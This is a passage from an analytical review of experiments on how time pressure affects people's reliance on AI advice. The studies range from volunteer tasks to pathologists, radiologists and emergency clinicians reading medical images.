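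People who have little time after the advice arrives seem to rely on it less, although the usual worry is that they will rely on it more. Cao and colleagues found that people tended to stick to their first answer. Changing it requires working out why the AI disagrees, which a hurried person may not have time to do. A physician who has already written down a diagnosis might therefore rely too little on the AI's finding when rushed.

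Hua and colleagues limited only how long participants could view the photographs. Their 129 participants saw two photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and said whether both showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system. The researchers had truthfully told them that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Participants then gave a final answer with no time limit, but they could no longer see the photographs.

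| Viewing time | Right at first | Right after advice | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

(The figures for first answers follow from the averages that Hua and colleagues report.)

Participants changed their answers more often when they had seen the faces for less time, which Hua and colleagues interpret as greater reliance on the system. But the researchers also point out that less accurate first answers create more disagreements with an accurate system, and so more chances to switch. As a rough adjustment for this, dividing the number of changes by the number of wrong first answers gives about 48 changes per 100 wrong answers at 2 seconds, 49 at 5 seconds and 46 at 10 seconds. It seems that hurried participants were hardly more willing to defer to the system, and switched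 more often mainly because their first answers were wrong more often.

This experiment provides less evidence about over-reliance, because the system made only two mistakes at each viewing time. The incorrect advice reduced accuracy by 44% at 2 seconds, 45% at 5 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds, relative to participants' first answers. The differences between viewing times were not statistically significant, but with only two such cases per person, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

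Confidence made a much clearer difference. When the system was wrong, participants switched to its answer in 33% of cases where their first answer was a guess and in under 7% of cases where they felt definite about it. The relation between confidence and accuracy was similar at all three viewing times. If physicians behave the same way, haste might mislead them most when they are unsure to begin with.

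### Queues and requests for help

*Algorithm Reliance* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment whose time pressure was more like a caseload than an artificial countdown is. Participants served arriving customers, with an algorithm advising them on what to recommend. The researchers varied how fast customers arrived and how good the algorithm was. Participants were more willing to use the advice when customers arrived quickly and when the algorithm was better. The better algorithm improved their recommendations, but participants with the worse one made slightly worse recommendations than people who had no algorithm.

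Participants would have benefited from working faster in every condition, but those with an algorithm served customers more quickly than those without one only when the queue was busy and the algorithm was good. Deciding whether to follow advice takes time, and participants saved that time only once they stopped deliberating. In the busy condition with the good algorithm, they increasingly defaulted to its advice as the experiment went on. This habit would make it hard for them to notice if the algorithm got worse.

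Boussemart (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, measured how often people asked for automated help while planning simulated military strikes. The time requirements changed towards the end of the mission. Under pressure, participants used the automation significantly more often, but their way of solving the problem did not change significantly. People can ask for advice more often and still check it as carefully as before, so how often physicians open an AI tool would be weak evidence of over-reliance.

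### Habits that outlast the hurry

People may keep working as if they were hurried after the time pressure ends. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students searched for targets in two sessions, each either hurried or unhurried, with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Students who had learned to comply with the aid in a hurried first session kept complying in the second, even when they had time to overrule it, and they performed just as well.

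Swaroop and colleagues found a similar effect in their first experiment. They had 159 people solve the alien puzzles in four five-minute blocks, with clocks in every other block. After one block with clocks, people stayed fast in the blocks without them. Over-reliance on advice shown with the puzzle was 51% without clocks and 56% with them, but the difference was not significant. The clear effect appeared only in the second experiment, where each person worked either with clocks throughout or without them. Experiments that give the same people both long and short time limits may therefore underestimate the effect of time pressure.

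The habit's persistence helped the students because their aid was nearly always right, but it would be a problem with a less reliable aid. It also casts some doubt on the idea that giving people more time will quickly restore appropriate reliance. However, the experiments lasted minutes or a couple of sessions, so they don't show how long such habits would last in a physician who moved from a busy shift to a quiet one.

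Swaroop and colleagues also found that individual differences in over-reliance were stable. When they split participants into those who over-relied more and those who over-relied less, the split in the first half of the experiment predicted the split in the second half. In the main experiment, this held with and without time pressure. Personality questionnaires predicted over-reliance only marginally.

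In the experiment with alternating timed and untimed blocks, participants' behaviour in the first block predicted their behaviour in the other three only if the first block was timed. This difference is tentative because the two comparisons included only 59 and 41 people. If it held for physicians, how they used a tool in a calm training session would be a poor predictor of how they would use it in a hurry.

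People who over-relied less scored higher with the AI than either the AI alone or people working alone, but those who over-relied more did not. An exploratory analysis suggests that the order of advice mattered most for the people who over-relied more. On hard puzzles under time pressure, they scored 55% when the advice came with the puzzle and 70% when they had to answer first.

Few trials are set up to detect such changes over time. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 addressed how people's behaviour adapts with repeated use. They propose separating the effect of first seeing an algorithm's advice from the effect of having grown used to it. None of the experiments on time pressure described here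 separated the two.

### Why the results differ

One reason is that the aids differed in how much they could help. Comparing an aid's performance with that of the people using it is more informative than looking at its reliability alone.

| Task | People with more time | People with less time | Aid | Reliance when hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien puzzles | 66% | 51% | 70% | Rose if advice came with the puzzle |
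| Harder face pairs | 68% | 63% | 92% | More answers changed |
| Easier face pairs | 84.5% on average | 84.5% on average | 92% | No significant change |
| Luggage with movable window | 90% | 84% | 85% | No sign of a rise |

The easier face pairs come from *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use* (2023), a thesis that tested 56 psychology students with the same viewing times and system accuracy as Hua and colleagues. The luggage figures for people include the half of the bags for which they had the aid. Reliance rose on the two tasks where people did poorly on their own, which agrees with Tunstall and Rice's findings on difficult targets. The pattern fits the idea that people rely on an aid roughly in proportion to their need for it, but four experiments that differ in many other ways can't establish a rule.

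The luggage experiment doesn't fit this account perfectly. The percentage of correct answers depends on how readily someone says "weapon", so Rieger and colleagues also calculated sensitivity, which measures how well a person or aid tells bags with weapons from bags without, regardless of that tendency. The aid scored 2.59, hurried participants 1.96 and unhurried participants 2.81. Hurried participants could therefore have gained from using the aid, but they did not rely on it more than unhurried participants did.

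The aid's pattern of errors may explain why. In each block of 60 bags, half of which contained a weapon, the aid gave eight false alarms and missed one weapon. Red frames were therefore right 78% of the time (29 of 37) and green frames 96% of the time (22 of 23). A hurried person could sensibly have accepted the green frames and spent the time saved on bags with red ones. But participants would have seen false alarms much more often than misses, and may have come to distrust the aid as a whole. Diagnostic AI can have the same imbalance, as with the breathing-tube tool whose alerts were right only 42% of the time.

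In *Under Pressure*, a thesis from Utrecht University, people with enough time disagreed too readily with low-quality AI advice. Time pressure reduced this tendency, but it did not make people rely more on high-quality AI advice. In the drone experiments, by contrast, hurried people followed good advice more. The Utrecht participants may already have been following good advice as much as they were going to, or the time pressure may have been milder.

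*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine under different forms of pressure. One was a bonus for correct answers within a time limit. Appropriate reliance on the AI sometimes improved under pressure and sometimes got worse. Because a bonus with a deadline gives people a reason to be careful as well as to hurry, its effect can't be put down to time alone.

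Together, the experiments suggest that time pressure is most likely to increase reliance on automated advice when the case is hard, the tool is clearly better than the hurried person, the time limit is severe, and the advice is visible from the start. An AI overlay on a difficult scan could meet all these conditions. Time pressure is least likely to increase reliance when people have already committed to an answer and have only a moment to reconsider it.

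### Can volunteers stand in for physicians?

Some of these experiments' findings probably apply to anyone. Confirming that something is absent takes longer than finding it, and physicians can be as reluctant as students to revise a first answer.

The most obvious difference between physicians and volunteers is skill. When researchers showed medical images for between a quarter of a second and two seconds, radiologists and cytologists (specialists who examine cells) detected subtle abnormalities better than chance, while non-experts did not. A hurried physician therefore often has an impression to compare with the AI's output, while a volunteer might have none. Experiments on volunteers may therefore exaggerate how much haste increases reliance. But the experts could not say where in the image the abnormality was. After only a glance, a physician might sense that an "all clear" from the AI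 is wrong but be unable to find the reason, or might be unable to tell whether the AI has marked the right spot.

Haste can make experts less accurate too. Hua and colleagues cite research in which professional facial examiners, like novices, matched faces less accurately after 2 seconds than after 30. They also cite evidence that experience alone often brings little improvement at this task.

Mistakes also have much more serious consequences for physicians, which could make them check more carefully even when hurried. Swaroop and colleagues paid a $3 bonus to the best performer in each group, and nobody was harmed if an alien got the wrong medicine. Physicians also have the patient's history and years of training to draw on, whereas participants had everything they needed for the puzzles on the screen.

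Half of the suitcases in the movable-window experiment contained weapons, whereas many of the findings that physicians look for are rare. A physician may read dozens of normal images in a row with an AI that is right about nearly all of them, which gives far more opportunity to get used to skipping the check. The experiment may understate the problem in this respect.

For these reasons, the effects can't be assumed to be the same size in hospitals. Swaroop and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that experts may behave much like online volunteers when they use AI, but say it is unknown whether this remains true under time pressure.

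## What happened when pathologists used AI against a countdown?

The most direct test of whether time pressure makes physicians over-rely on diagnostic AI comes from pathology. The study varied how much time participants had, nearly all of them were physicians, and a real AI read the images. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results, and the same group later published two further analyses. All three papers use data from the same 28 people, so they are not independent evidence.

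The participants were 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one non-physician member of a pathology department's staff. More than half had over 15 years' experience.

### Estimating the share of tumour cells

Each participant looked at small patches of digitised tissue slides and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if too little of the DNA in the sample comes from the tumour. For direct DNA sequencing, at least 25% of the cells should be tumour cells. If a pathologist estimates 35% when the true figure is 15%, the laboratory may run the test and miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Underestimates can also mislead, but the consequences are usually less serious.

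The estimate is hard to make by eye because it depends on the number of tumour cells, not the area they cover, and a few large tumour cells can fill more of an image than many small inflammatory cells. Counting every cell would be more accurate, but it takes too long for routine work, so pathologists make a quick visual estimate. They often disagree with one another.

In the first round, participants assessed 20 patches of breast and colorectal cancer tissue on their own. Two weeks later, they assessed the same patches with an AI that classified each cell it detected and calculated the percentage. The researchers had trained the AI on only one of the study's three image collections. It was highly accurate on about half the patches and made substantial errors on the rest.

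The screen showed the AI's percentage, along with the tumour cell and the non-tumour cell it had classified with the most confidence. Participants could also switch on coloured dots showing how it had classified the cells. If many "tumour" dots sat on inflammatory cells, the percentage was too high. Participants could check the percentage this way, but doing so took much longer than just reading it.

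In each round, participants assessed half the patches against a 10-second countdown. The researchers first calculated that a person needs about seven seconds to think, point and type. Pilot testers found that too short, so the team chose 10 seconds, the average pace of the fastest tester. A coloured bar showed the time remaining by shrinking, and the tissue image and the AI's output blurred three-quarters of the way through the countdown. Participants could still enter an answer after it ended, so the limit restricted viewing time more than answering time.

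Each person began both rounds with the same set of patches and the same time condition. Each hurried estimate made with AI can therefore be compared with a hurried estimate made without it.

### Accuracy and reliance

| Measure | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Normalised weight of advice | 0.48 | 0.54 |
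| Regression weight on own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Regression weight on the AI's figure | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases (percentage points) | 19.42 | 27.79 |

Participants were significantly more accurate with the AI than without it. The countdown increased their average error by 1.74 points when they worked alone and by 0.49 points when they had the AI. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant (p = 0.46), so it is only weak evidence that the AI protected them from the effects of haste. The analysis may have lacked the power to detect such an effect. Its reported degrees of freedom, 1 and 108, fit a test that treats the participants' 112 average scores as independent, although they came from 28 people with four scores each.

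It is uncertain even whether time pressure harmed pathologists' performance without AI. The researchers report p = 0.045 from a one-tailed test, which can detect only a change in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.09.

The evidence that reliance increased is stronger. The normalised weight of advice, which runs from 0 for ignoring the AI to 1 for adopting its figure, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017, two-tailed). Another of the group's papers gives the averages as 0.49 and 0.55.

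The regression weights describe how well the participant's first estimate and the AI's figure predict the final estimate:

final estimate = constant + a × first estimate + b × AI's figure

If a pathologist first estimates 20% and the AI displays 40%, the weights in the table, leaving out the constant, predict a final estimate of 27.8% without a countdown and 29.2% with one. The countdown moves the estimate about 1.4 points towards the AI's, and a shift that small will rarely take an estimate across the 25% threshold. The researchers fitted the two conditions separately and did not test whether the AI's weight differed between them.

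### Should the hurried pathologists have relied on it more?

The formula for the best weight on the AI, from the section on why time might matter, gives a way to judge the increase. Suppose the AI's errors were as large as those the pathologists made without a countdown. With time, the best weight is then 0.50. Under the countdown it is

15.29² / (15.29² + 13.55²) = 0.56

The pathologists' own loss of accuracy would therefore justify an increase of about 0.06, which is what the experiment found. This match depends on the formula's assumptions that estimates are unbiased and errors are independent, and on average errors being proportional to standard deviations. The normalised weight of advice also only approximates the weight in the formula.

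The assumption about the AI's accuracy has little effect on how much the best weight increases. If the AI's average error were 10 points, the best weight would rise from 0.65 to 0.70, and if it were 20 points, from 0.31 to 0.37. There is also some evidence that the AI and the pathologists were similarly accurate. The AI's figure was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate in 297 cases and further away in 234.

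It is harder to defend the assumption that the pathologists' errors are independent of the AI's, because a badly stained patch may mislead both. If their errors were correlated at 0.5, the best weight would rise from 0.50 to 0.62, and the pathologists would have increased their reliance too little. But if the countdown did not really make them less accurate, they had no reason to rely on the AI more.

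Radiologists may not account for errors they share with AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own information. On average, seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance. The experiment varied what information they received but not how much time they had.

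### Reliance or second thoughts?

No group in the pathology experiment repeated the task without AI, so some of the changes counted as reliance may just be second thoughts.

This problem could be large. A pathologist might ignore the AI and make a fresh estimate in the second round. If the pathologist and the AI make independent errors of similar size, the new estimate is as likely to land near the AI's figure as near the pathologist's first estimate. The normalised weight of advice would then average 0.5, almost the same as the experiment's results. A score near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that pathologists relied on the AI at all.

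The regression weights have the same weakness. Suppose the true percentages have a standard deviation of 25 points across patches, and the pathologist's and the AI's errors each have a standard deviation of 17 points. If the pathologist ignored the AI, the regression would still give the AI's figure a weight of 0.41, because that figure helps predict the true percentage and the pathologist's second estimate depends on the true percentage. If haste raised the standard deviation of the pathologist's errors to 19 points, the weight would rise to 0.44, even though the pathologist still ignored the AI. That rise is nearly half as large as the one in the experiment.

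Real pathologists probably repeat some of their own mistakes, which would make these artificial weights smaller. In this example, haste would also raise the normalised weight of advice only to about 0.51, so second thoughts alone do not easily explain a rise from 0.48 to 0.54. Participants also became more accurate in the second round, which suggests that they used the AI, though practice may have helped, since the AI round always came second.

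The gain in accuracy was modest, however. If participants had averaged their estimates with equally accurate, independent ones, their average error should have fallen from 13.55 points to about 9.6, but it fell only to 11.74. Either the AI was less accurate than the participants, it shared many of their errors, or they used it less than the reliance scores suggest.

Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether participants responded to the quality of the advice. The AI's regression weight was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The researchers conclude that pathologists discounted bad advice but could not disregard it entirely. That may be right, but sorting the cases this way would produce some of the difference by itself. When the AI is closer, it is often because the first estimate was unusually poor, and a second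 attempt would then tend to move towards the AI's figure even if the pathologist had not seen it.

### Right answers given up

To count negative consultations, the researchers classified each estimate as above or below the 25% threshold. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (about 7%), a participant switched from the correct side to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. There were 19 such cases in each time condition, and the researchers concluded that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent.

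Because this rate includes every AI-aided estimate, it does not show how well participants resisted wrong advice. Relative self-reliance would show that, but calculating it requires knowing how often participants were right at first and the AI was wrong, which the papers do not report. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for 5 of the 20 patches, and participants were right at first in 100 of the resulting 140 estimates. They would then have given up their right answer in 38% of those 100 estimates. If the AI was wrong on 3 patches and participants were right at first in 60 of 84 estimates, the figure would be 63%.

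For the same reason, equal counts do not prove that participants resisted wrong advice equally well in both conditions. If time pressure made their first answers worse, they had fewer right answers to give up, and 19 cases would be a larger share of those answers. With such small numbers, the experiment could also have missed a fairly large change in either direction.

No patients received answers in this experiment, although an article in The Pathologist, a trade magazine, quotes a description of the 7% as "a figure that represents real patients receiving wrong answers". Some of the 38 cases may have been trivial changes, since a move from 24% to 26% crosses the threshold, and others may have been second thoughts that the AI did not cause.

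Participants also crossed the threshold to agree with the AI in 29 cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right, so 38 of the 67 switches to the AI's side replaced a correct classification with a wrong one. The AI improved the average estimate, but the switches it seems to have prompted resulted in a net loss of nine correct classifications. The imbalance could easily be chance, since 67 coin tosses often split at least this unevenly. Still, a hospital that cares mainly about the 25% threshold should not assume that a smaller average error means fewer wrong decisions.

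### Did time pressure make the mistakes worse?

In the negative consultations, pathologists' final estimates were off by an average of 19.42 points without a countdown and 27.79 points with one. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, and suggest that this happened because pathologists relied more on the AI.

The difference of 8.4 points comes from just 19 cases in each condition, and errors within each group varied widely, with standard deviations of 17.37 and 20.71. A rough comparison of the two averages gives

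t = (27.79 − 19.42) / √(17.37²/19 + 20.71²/19) = 1.35

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.19, and the 95% confidence interval runs from mistakes about 4 points smaller under the countdown to mistakes 21 points larger. The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the cases as independent, although several may come from the same person or the same misleading patch. The researchers reported only descriptive statistics for these cases, so the claim about severity still needs testing in a larger study.

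Greater reliance on the AI is also unlikely to explain a difference this large. Across all estimates, the AI's regression weight was 0.07 higher with the countdown. If the rise was similar in the negative consultations and the AI's figure was 40 points from the first estimate, the extra weight would move the final estimate by 2.8 points. To move it by 8.4 points, the AI's figure would have to be 120 points away, which is impossible on a percentage scale. If the difference in severity is real, most of it probably has another cause, such as worse first estimates or larger AI errors on the patches involved.

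### Experience and confidence

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues divided experience into four bands, from under 5 years to over 15, and the normalised weight of advice fell by 0.06 with each higher band. The model therefore predicts a difference of 0.18 between the least and most experienced, three times the effect of the countdown. But only two participants were in the lowest band, so the study provides little evidence about beginners.

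The veterans may have rejected good advice as well as bad, so they did not necessarily rely on the AI more appropriately. The researchers acknowledge that experience could lead to under-reliance. The model also left out time pressure, so it does not show whether experience helps physicians resist wrong advice when they are in a hurry.

Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each unaided and AI-aided estimate. Each extra point of confidence in the unaided estimate was associated with a weight of advice 0.03 lower (p = 0.050), similar to what Hua and colleagues found in volunteers matching faces. Each extra point in the AI-aided estimate was associated with a weight 0.08 higher. The researchers suggest that people follow the AI more when they feel reassured by it. The reverse is just as plausible, because people who have settled on a figure close to the AI's may feel surer of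 it.

### When the AI repeats the pathologist's mistake

An AI can also do harm by reinforcing a physician's mistake. A pathologist who estimates 40% when the true figure is 20% may feel vindicated if the AI displays 45%. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) used the same experiment in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* to study this as a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. They expected time pressure to make it worse.

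The researchers selected 216 cases in which the pathologist's first estimate, the AI's figure and the final estimate all erred in the same direction, and the final estimate was off by more than 5 points. For each extra point between the first estimate and the AI's figure, the final estimate was 0.61 points further from the AI's figure. The increase was 0.65 points without a countdown and 0.56 with one. The researchers took this increase as a sign of confirmation bias, since pathologists stayed closer to advice that resembled their own view, and concluded that time pressure weakened the bias.

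But a pathologist with no preference for agreeable advice would produce the same pattern. If someone always gives the AI a weight of w, then

final estimate − AI's figure = (1 − w) × (first estimate − AI's figure)

A constant weight of 0.39 therefore gives a slope of 0.61. The slopes of 0.65 and 0.56 correspond to weights of 0.35 and 0.44, so the apparent fall in confirmation bias under time pressure may just be the rise in reliance on the AI, measured another way.

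The researchers recognised that a fixed weight could explain the slope, so they ran a second analysis to rule it out. They compared 78 cases in which the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the pathologist's wrong first estimate with 139 in which it was further away. The AI's regression weight was 0.60 in the close cases and 0.43 in the far ones, which is the pattern expected from confirmation bias. However, when the two estimates are close, it is hard to tell which one the pathologist followed. The standard errors were 0.17 and 0.06, so chance alone would often produce a gap of about this size between the weights. The analysis also did not separate hurried from unhurried cases, so it cannot show whether time pressure changes the bias.

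Confidence differed more, averaging 3.87 when the AI was close to participants' wrong first estimate and 3.24 when it was far from it. Agreement may have reassured them, though some patches may have been easier for both the pathologists and the AI. If agreement does reassure people who are wrong, a busy physician might accept it instead of taking a second look.

### Ten seconds and a day's work

Physicians read some medical images in less than 10 seconds. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, readers took a median of 6 seconds per case without AI and 3 seconds with it. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, cites a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which the average reading time fell from 14.8 seconds to 13.3 with AI. A 10-second limit would barely affect most of those ultrasound readings but would cut short many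 of the X-ray readings.

It is unclear how much pressure the 10-second countdown put on the pathologists, because the papers do not report how long participants took without it or how hurried they felt. In the AI round, their average confidence rating was almost the same without the countdown (3.65) as with it (3.63). Perhaps 10 seconds was nearly enough for a quick visual estimate, or perhaps the AI's figure reassured them when they had less time to look.

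A physician with a large caseload can choose to spend more time on some cases than on others. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified, and 99 seconds on those that triggered its safety net, an alert that prompts a second look. The countdown prevented such choices, so the experiment may exaggerate over-reliance on hard cases and understate it on cases that look easy, which a busy physician might look at for only three seconds.

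The countdown may also have favoured the AI in a way that a large caseload would not, because the screen blurred, whereas in a hospital the image stays sharp. A pathologist can read and remember a percentage before the blur, but not every cell, so someone who answered late might still have had the AI's figure in mind without being able to look closely at the tissue again.

In other respects, the experiment was easier than clinical work. Viewing ten patches for 10 seconds each takes less than two minutes, which is too short for fatigue to build up or for participants to form the habits that come from weeks of using the same tool. Participants could not consult a clinical history or other slides, so the experiment could not show whether pathologists skip these when hurried. They also knew no patient depended on their answers, which may have made them less careful.

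A second experiment with longer sessions and a queue of cases could settle some of this. But outside emergency and intensive care, no other experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have set a time limit for physicians using AI to read images. Martinelli and colleagues timed residents, but on written questions and without showing them the AI's answers.

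## What is known from emergency and intensive care?

Emergency departments and intensive care units seem the most likely places for time pressure to change how physicians use diagnostic AI. Physicians there may have only minutes to act while looking after several patients at once, and colleagues may interrupt them as they read an X-ray.

The first person to read the image is also often not a radiologist. More than half of patients admitted to emergency departments have a chest X-ray ordered, but the radiologist's report can take hours, according to an emergency-care researcher quoted in The Medical Republic's *AI boosts emergency doctors’ accuracy on chest x-rays*. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) notes that in Turkish hospitals, a general practitioner or trainee may be the only person making decisions on a night shift.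 Busy intensive care units can take hundreds of chest X-rays a day to check breathing tubes. HospiMedica's *Chest X-Ray AI System Assists in Checking Endotracheal Tube Placement* (2023) reports that physicians there often look at the images themselves so they can move a misplaced tube at once.

No experiment appears to have varied how much time emergency or intensive care physicians had when using an image-reading tool. The claim that time pressure makes them over-rely on such tools is therefore an inference from reader studies that did not vary time, experiments with treatment advice, and the findings from volunteers and pathologists.

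### Reading chest X-rays with AI

Novak and colleagues tested the GE HealthCare breathing-tube tool with 18 clinicians, 12 of them doctors and the rest radiographers or advanced care practitioners. The clinicians read 400 chest X-rays, measured the distance from the tube's tip to the carina by hand, and classified each tube as too high, too low or well placed. Four weeks after finishing, they began reading the same X-rays again with the AI's overlay and measurement.

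| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All tubes classified correctly | 73.6% | 77.4% |
| Critically misplaced tubes | 79.3% | 89.0% |
| Critically misplaced, too high | 52.0% | 77.5% |
| Critically misplaced, too low | 88.9% | 93.1% |
| Average time per X-ray | 35.7 seconds | 36.0 seconds |

A tube counted as critically misplaced if its tip was less than 2 cm or more than 8 cm above the carina. The AI helped most with tubes that were far too high, which clinicians identified only about half the time without it. The three intensive care doctors improved by 6.9 percentage points overall, but three people are too few to represent their specialty.

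The overlay displayed the distance that the clinicians had been measuring by hand, so anyone who accepted it without checking should have finished sooner. Since the average reading time didn't fall, the clinicians may have spent the time they saved checking the AI's marks or measuring the distance again themselves. A physician in a hurry would be tempted to skip these checks.

The clinicians were probably not in a hurry. Reading 400 X-rays at 36 seconds each takes about four hours, and they had three weeks for the first round. Novak and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians were free of the distractions of a busy hospital. They suggest that this raised accuracy without AI and so made the tool look less helpful than it would be in practice. That may be right, but calm conditions also made it easier to notice the tool's mistakes, so the study may understate the harm as well as the benefit.

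The published results don't show how readers responded when the AI's measurement was wrong, so neither reliance rate can be calculated. When readers wrongly classified a well-placed tube as misplaced, they were slightly more confident with AI than without it, which is one hint of a problem.

The Australian experiment described in The Medical Republic had similar results with a broader tool, which can identify up to 124 findings on a chest X-ray. Two hundred emergency doctors assessed 18 simulated cases with and without the AI. With it, their diagnoses improved by 5.9 percentage points and their decisions about care by 3.2. Senior resident medical officers, who are fairly junior hospital doctors, improved their diagnoses by 11.8 points. The article describes AI-assisted diagnosis as faster, but the researchers concluded only that reading time did not meaningfully increase.

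This experiment was part of Macquarie University's *CXR AI in ED* project, which ran from July 2022 to April 2023. Lyell and colleagues published the results in 2025. The tool is therefore several years old, and current ones may do better. The research centre that funded the study had also supported the tool's development.

### Correct alerts that physicians did not act on

Two studies of pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, give a better idea of how often physicians turn down good advice. A small pneumothorax may need no treatment and may show on an X-ray only as a faint line, but it can quickly become life-threatening, especially in a patient on a ventilator.

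Cırıl and colleagues sent 20 chest X-rays to 231 physicians in Turkish emergency departments. Half the images showed a pneumothorax. For each X-ray, the physicians first said whether they suspected a pneumothorax, then saw the AI's output and said whether they would order a CT scan. The AI was right about every image, so the experiment could reveal under-reliance but not over-reliance.

In the subtle cases, physicians initially answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times. After the AI marked one, they chose a CT scan in 211 of these cases. Taken at face value, this means they accepted correct advice 62% of the time.

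That figure is uncertain because a physician convinced by the AI might have seen no need for a scan. About 30% of all response pairs were also inconsistent, as when a physician reported seeing a pneumothorax and then said the AI had made them drop the CT. The share of physicians choosing a scan rose by 5.7 percentage points even on normal X-rays, where the AI had marked nothing. An alert can't explain that rise, so the different wording of the two questions probably accounts for some of the change.

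Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, tested six intensive care doctors on X-rays of patients lying flat, which are harder to read than upright ones. Each doctor gave an answer, saw a heatmap from the AI, and immediately answered again. The three residents found 46.8% of pneumothoraces alone and 57.3% with the AI. The three specialists found about two-thirds with or without the AI, but the rate at which they correctly ruled out a pneumothorax rose from 90.9% to 95.6% with it.

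The residents found 71% of large pneumothoraces alone and 89% with the AI, but the AI alone found 97%, so they could have gained more from it. The comparison is rough because each doctor read a different set of images, but it suggests that the residents rejected some correct heatmaps, perhaps because they had trouble interpreting them. The software also detects lung nodules and consolidation (areas of lung filled with fluid or other material), and its heatmap doesn't show which of the three it has found. A doctor has to work that out from the coloured region, so haste could easily increase under-reliance on this tool.

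Neither study varied how much time the doctors had. In both, doctors gave a first answer before seeing the AI's output, a procedure that tended to limit over-reliance in the laboratory experiments. A doctor who opens an X-ray with the heatmap already on it may behave differently.

### Deliberately biased AI

Studies in which the AI is always right, or which report only average accuracy, provide little evidence about over-reliance. To address this, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) built errors into the AI they tested in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 clinicians nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly can't supply enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. Each case included the patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia,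 heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease.

The trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes the biased AI models' errors. Each clinician saw standard AI predictions in three cases and biased ones in another three. One biased model always rated heart failure as highly likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. Another always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over, and a third did the same for COPD when the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

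According to a summary on pslhub (2023), a patient-safety site, standard AI predictions with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline, and biased predictions lowered it by 11.3. If these effects held in practice, the AI would improve average accuracy as long as the bias affected fewer than about 28% of cases, since 4.4 / (4.4 + 11.3) = 0.28. Patients in the affected group would still be worse off, and a hospital that tracked only average accuracy might not notice that the tool was misleading physicians about nearly every patient with obesity.

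The trial also tested whether explanations helped clinicians catch the errors. The Hospitalist reports that 226 participants saw image-based explanations along with the AI's predictions and 231 saw predictions alone. The explanations did not reduce the harm from biased predictions. This fits the finding from the maze experiments that an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. Highlighting part of an X-ray doesn't show whether the abnormality there is real, so a clinician still has to read the X-ray to check the prediction.

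These errors were systematic, so a clinician could in principle have learned to spot them, but three cases gave little opportunity. A clinician who uses a tool for months has a better chance of noticing that it flags pneumonia in every elderly patient, provided they find out afterwards which diagnoses were right. Emergency physicians often don't find out, because their patients move to other wards.

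The trial did not vary how much time participants had, and they were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants rather than specialists in emergency or intensive care. But wrong advice did considerable damage even though the researchers did not set out to hurry anyone, so time pressure can't be the only cause of over-reliance.

### Thirty seconds to decide on treatment

The study that comes closest to testing hurried physicians in critical care is about treatment decisions, not image reading. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 surgeons and emergency and critical care clinicians to decide whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or a neurosurgical intervention. The 12 cases came from real patients. In each case, a voice recording of about 90 seconds reported what the ambulance crew and the examining clinician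 had found. Participants could answer at any time up to 30 seconds after the recording ended.

Participants had no help in some cases. In others, a display collected the findings as a recorded voice reported them. In a third group, the display also showed recommendations from a simulated AI after the recording ended. Each participant received nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones.

Everyone had the same time limit, so the experiment can't show what effect the limit had. It may not have created much pressure either, because participants ran out of time in only 8 of the 816 decisions. (One participant had technical problems, so these decisions come from the other 34.)

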